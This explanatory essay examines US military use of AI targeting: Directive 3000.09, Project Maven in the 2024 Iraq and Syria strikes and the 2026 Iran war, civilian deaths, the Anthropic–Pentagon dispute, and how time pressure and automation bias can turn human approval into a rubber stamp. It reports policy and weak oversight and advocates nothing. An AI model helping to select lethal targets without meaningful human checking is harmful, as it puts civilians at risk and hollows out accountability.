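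Moore's other demands are partly met at best. A task force from the office is streamlining work in the 82nd Airborne Division and the 18th Airborne Corps, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. But Stanley said in September that the department was still looking at how to change the way it brings agents into its work. The department has the January orders and a new War Data Platform to join up its data, though it has not published how many databases an analyst can now search together.

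Software repairs within hours are more feasible than in 2022 because AI can now write much of the code. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that new Pentagon procedures for such development came into force in September. But the military still depends on a vendor, the software company Palantir, for its flagship AI software, the Maven Smart System. How quickly units can get it fixed is not public.

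Stanley has also faced a shortage of computing capacity, a problem that Moore played down. Asked in 2022 whether AI depended on powerful hardware, Moore told the senators that hardware and software were both improving quickly. Horvitz and Lohn were more cautious because the largest models already needed a lot of equipment and energy. In September 2026 Stanley said that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", mainly because the Pentagon and industry lacked the computing capacity to run it. He wanted the department to choose models no bigger than each task required.

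## Human oversight in Moore's words and in Central Command's practice

In his April 2023 interview with Fox News, Andrew Moore said people were right to be concerned about autonomous weapons. He added that in all his dealings with the US military, he had "never once heard" anyone suggest that creating them would be a good idea. He also believed the United States was in a race to build more responsible AI than its adversaries. He said some countries were getting "scarily good" at using AI for illegal surveillance, and America had to be ready to counter them.

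He made a related point to Defense One about the Middle East, where several countries were already experimenting with AI. He said the US wanted to show that a country could adopt AI in line with democratic values and still get a return on its investment, which would contrast with how China deploys it.

In the same Fox News interview, Schuyler Moore said that the Pentagon "must and will always have a human in the loop" to make the final decision. In her view, AI should improve people's decisions, not make them. Fox News reported that both advisers saw AI as an aid to human decisions, but Andrew Moore had only described what he had heard, while she made a promise about the future.

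### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The Pentagon had revised its policy on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), three months before the interview. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might well satisfy it by confirming that only enemy warships are in an area and then launching a weapon that picks one of them by itself.

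The directive controls such weapons mainly through reviews. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, including those that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The directive does not cover mines or cyber capabilities.

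Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said the policy was meant to ensure the department could field autonomous weapons safely and lawfully if it needed them. The spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon.

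Horowitz told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. One is the Phalanx, a ship's gun. If more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an automatic mode, in which an algorithm finds and shoots at them. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that militaries have seldom used such modes in war. There have been accidents, including "a couple" of friendly-fire incidents with the Patriot air defence system in 2003.

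Scharre also said that senior American officers talk about keeping humans in the loop, but that this is "not actually official US policy". Schuyler Moore was therefore describing a strong belief within the military, and a later commander or defense secretary could abandon it without violating the directive.

Andrew Moore's claim is harder to test because nobody can check what he had heard. It may be true if he meant machines that hunt people, as opposed to guns that shoot down missiles. But he knew the main argument for autonomy. He had served on the National Security Commission on AI, and at his 2022 Senate hearing Senator Mike Rounds read out a passage from its final report in which the commission warned that human operators could not keep up with drone swarms or missile attacks without help from AI-enabled machines. Robert Work, with whom Moore had co-chaired a task force, once asked how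 the US should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make worse decisions but make them faster. Work was not recommending Terminators, so his remark doesn't contradict Moore.

In August 2023, four months after the interview, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap autonomous drones. Replicator does not show that Moore was wrong either, because a drone can fly itself while a person chooses the target. But the department was moving quickly towards machines that a software change could turn into autonomous weapons.

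### Cyberattacks and the 99.99% standard

Moore did not want a human involved in every automated decision. In 2022 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee's cyber panel that a defender should be watching for millions of known attacks every second, and that "you cannot possibly afford to use humans for that". This is compatible with his worry about weapons, because an airstrike is irreversible, while wrongly blocking a computer connection usually causes a delay and can be undone by an engineer.

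Moore later told Queirós, in *A Calculated Decision*, that automation is responsible only where AI does the right thing 99.99% of the time. The article is a flattering profile of Moore's company, Lovelace, and seems to date from 2025. He also complained in it about online videos of robots that show one success and leave out 99 failures.

Over 10,000 decisions, a system that is right 99.99% of the time makes one mistake on average. At 99% it makes 100, and at 90% it makes 1,000. Lovelace's advertised accuracy of more than 99.5% could mean up to 50 mistakes. That would not necessarily break Moore's rule if a person checks the results, because the rule was about automation. Moore did not say how reliable an AI must be when it only advises.

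The standard also depends on which decisions one counts. If one ship in 10,000 carries illegal weapons, software that clears every ship is right 99.99% of the time but never finds a weapon. For targeting, the useful figures would be how often the software labels a civilian object as a military one and how often it misses a real threat.

Proving that a system meets the standard is hard too. To be 95% confident, a tester would need about 30,000 consecutive error-free trials under conditions like those of actual use. Moore also wanted users to repair their tools within hours, but after a substantial repair the old trials may no longer apply. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if the algorithms have changed enough to put the weapon outside its earlier approval.

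### The airstrikes of February 2024

On 2 February 2024 the US carried out more than 85 airstrikes on seven facilities in Iraq and Syria, after an attack on a base in Jordan killed three American service members. Schuyler Moore said in Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* that computer vision had helped narrow down the targets. It had also helped find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. Bloomberg called this the strongest known confirmation that the US military was using AI to identify targets it then hit.

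The algorithms came from Project Maven. Central Command had tried them in exercises for about a year and began using them in operations after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Schuyler Moore said they helped find potential targets but did not verify them or fire at them. A human checked the result of every step that involved AI, and in her experience "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off".

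The command had also tested a more ambitious tool in late 2023, which recommended the order of attack and the best weapon for each target. She said such systems "frequently fell short" of humans. Her statement is useful evidence because it went against her interest as the head of the command's AI work. It also separates two tasks that people often lump together, since software that can spot a rocket launcher in an image may still be poor at deciding what to do about it.

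Andrew Moore was probably still advising the command at the time, but no known public source connects him to the strikes or the tests.

One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, who was standing a few metres from a parked car when it was hit. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths, and the *Independent* newspaper asked Central Command about AI. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Schuyler Moore had described.

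The second answer undermines the first. It also weakens the assurance that humans checked every step, because a command that cannot tell which strikes used AI cannot work out how often the AI was wrong or how often the checkers caught its errors. Under the Pentagon's AI principles, which Directive 3000.09 repeats, systems should be "traceable", with methods and data that people can audit. Records matter more if the software performs as unevenly as Airwars suggests. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly.

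### The war with Iran and the dispute with Anthropic

By the time the war with Iran began in February 2026, the command was heavily using the Maven Smart System. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson traces the system to the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven. He wanted a digital map of the battlefield on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. The system now combines its data feeds on one map, and AI helps to identify what they show. Early versions worked poorly in Ukraine, where the algorithms could not yet recognise tanks in snow. Staff collected new images and had companies retrain the models overnight, which is close to the speed of repair that Andrew Moore wanted.

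Manson said Central Command hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, about 6,000 in the first ten days and 7,800 by late March. She reported that Maven and Claude, Anthropic's language model, supported the operations. Claude sped up other work that leads to a decision, but did not pick out targets in images.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. We can't infer from this how long anyone spent on each, since planners may have chosen many of them weeks before and several teams can work in parallel. But some targets were moving or newly found, which leaves less time for checking.

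In the first days of the war, the US mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that someone had labelled the school as a military facility, apparently because of outdated data. The strike drew scrutiny to the military's use of AI, although NOTUS blamed the data and not the software. The strike is a counterexample to the idea that errors tend to be obvious. A reviewer who compared the coordinates with the target list would find a match and approve the strike. Only a reviewer with newer information, or the time to look for it, would notice that the list was wrong.

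Anthropic was meanwhile in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. In early March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", but the military reportedly continued to use Claude in the bombing of Iran.

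Horowitz thought the quarrel over weapons was needless. He told Schneider that Anthropic was probably right that large language models are not ready to run autonomous weapons, and that as far as he knew the Pentagon had not asked for this. A model that runs only in a distant data centre also cannot control an autonomous weapon, because the weapon must keep working after it loses its data link. Such a model can still help staff plan the attack, as Claude was reportedly doing.

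The Pentagon also wants other kinds of autonomous weapons. Manson described two under development: Goalkeeper, an aerial drone launched from a ship, and Whiplash, which turns jet skis into weapons. She said that efforts to get drones to recognise targets by themselves had not yet succeeded, partly because the software is difficult to fit onto many different drones. Planners expect to accept more errors at sea than in a city, because at sea they might declare an area a war zone and give civilian ships time to leave.

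### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of AI targeting doubt that the human in the loop provides much of a check. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, some warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The best-known example comes from Israel's war in Gaza. An Israeli intelligence source who worked with Lavender, a program that identified suspected Hamas members, said he would spend 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

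American procedures may be stricter, but the time pressure is similar. Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, who then led the Pentagon agency in charge of Maven, said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. He also said that a team of 20 using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If 20 people each checked an equal share of 1,000 decisions in an hour, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

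Besides the problem of time, people tend to trust a machine more than its record justifies, which psychologists call automation bias. Better software can make this worse. A reviewer whose tool is wrong one time in ten will stay alert, but if the tool is wrong one time in 10,000, the reviewer may approve thousands of correct suggestions before the first bad one and may have stopped checking by then. Something similar happened to Schneider, whose AI coding assistant prompted him to press a key to give it permission so many times that he searched for a way to turn the prompt off.

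Horowitz worries more about senior leaders than about soldiers. The military trains operators and gives them standard procedures, he said, but these do not necessarily apply to the leaders who look at Maven's dashboards and may know little about AI.

A counterargument is that AI can also give people more time to think. In remarks published by CSET in 2026, a researcher who studies the Maven Smart System called it "highly problematic" for a tool to answer yes or no when a soldier asks whether a strike would be lawful. The researcher contrasted this with a tool that finds the evidence faster and leaves the soldier to weigh it.

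In a hypothetical review, gathering evidence takes 50 minutes and judging it takes 10. If AI cuts the gathering to 5 minutes, the reviewer could spend 55 minutes on judgment, or keep judging for 10 minutes and review four targets an hour instead of one. The software permits both, and the second will tempt a commander under pressure to hit more targets.

The same researcher, who operated Tomahawk missiles and the Aegis missile-defence system at the age of 26, said that having a human in the loop is not automatically a failsafe. At worst, it only determines who gets blamed. To make oversight more effective, militaries need training, certification, regular exercises and engineers who work alongside the units. Central Command's exercises every 90 days meet part of this need. They do not establish whether reviewers in the Iran war had enough time, and the command has not published how many AI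 suggestions those reviewers rejected.

### New rules and a new command

Directive 3000.09 does little to address this because it covers weapons, and the Maven Smart System is software that helps people choose targets. Horowitz pointed out that separate Pentagon policy and the law of war govern the human role in a decision to use force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software, from sensor to strike, as a weapon system.

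On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked what the department would do if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment (Gallego (2026)). A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the 2023 text does not require that. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised version appears to be public as of early December.

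The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define human judgment in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished in June. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous system, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The department would also log failures and near misses. Such records might have answered the question about al-Rawi's death, if they covered targeting software. But the draft also urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it relies for testing on an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association noted.

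Hegseth went further on 30 September, when he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and wants the command operating by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission refers to unmanned systems in general, so people may still choose the targets for many of its drones. Even so, an adviser who dealt with the Pentagon in late 2026 would find it hard to repeat Moore's remark that he had never heard anyone there propose autonomous weapons.
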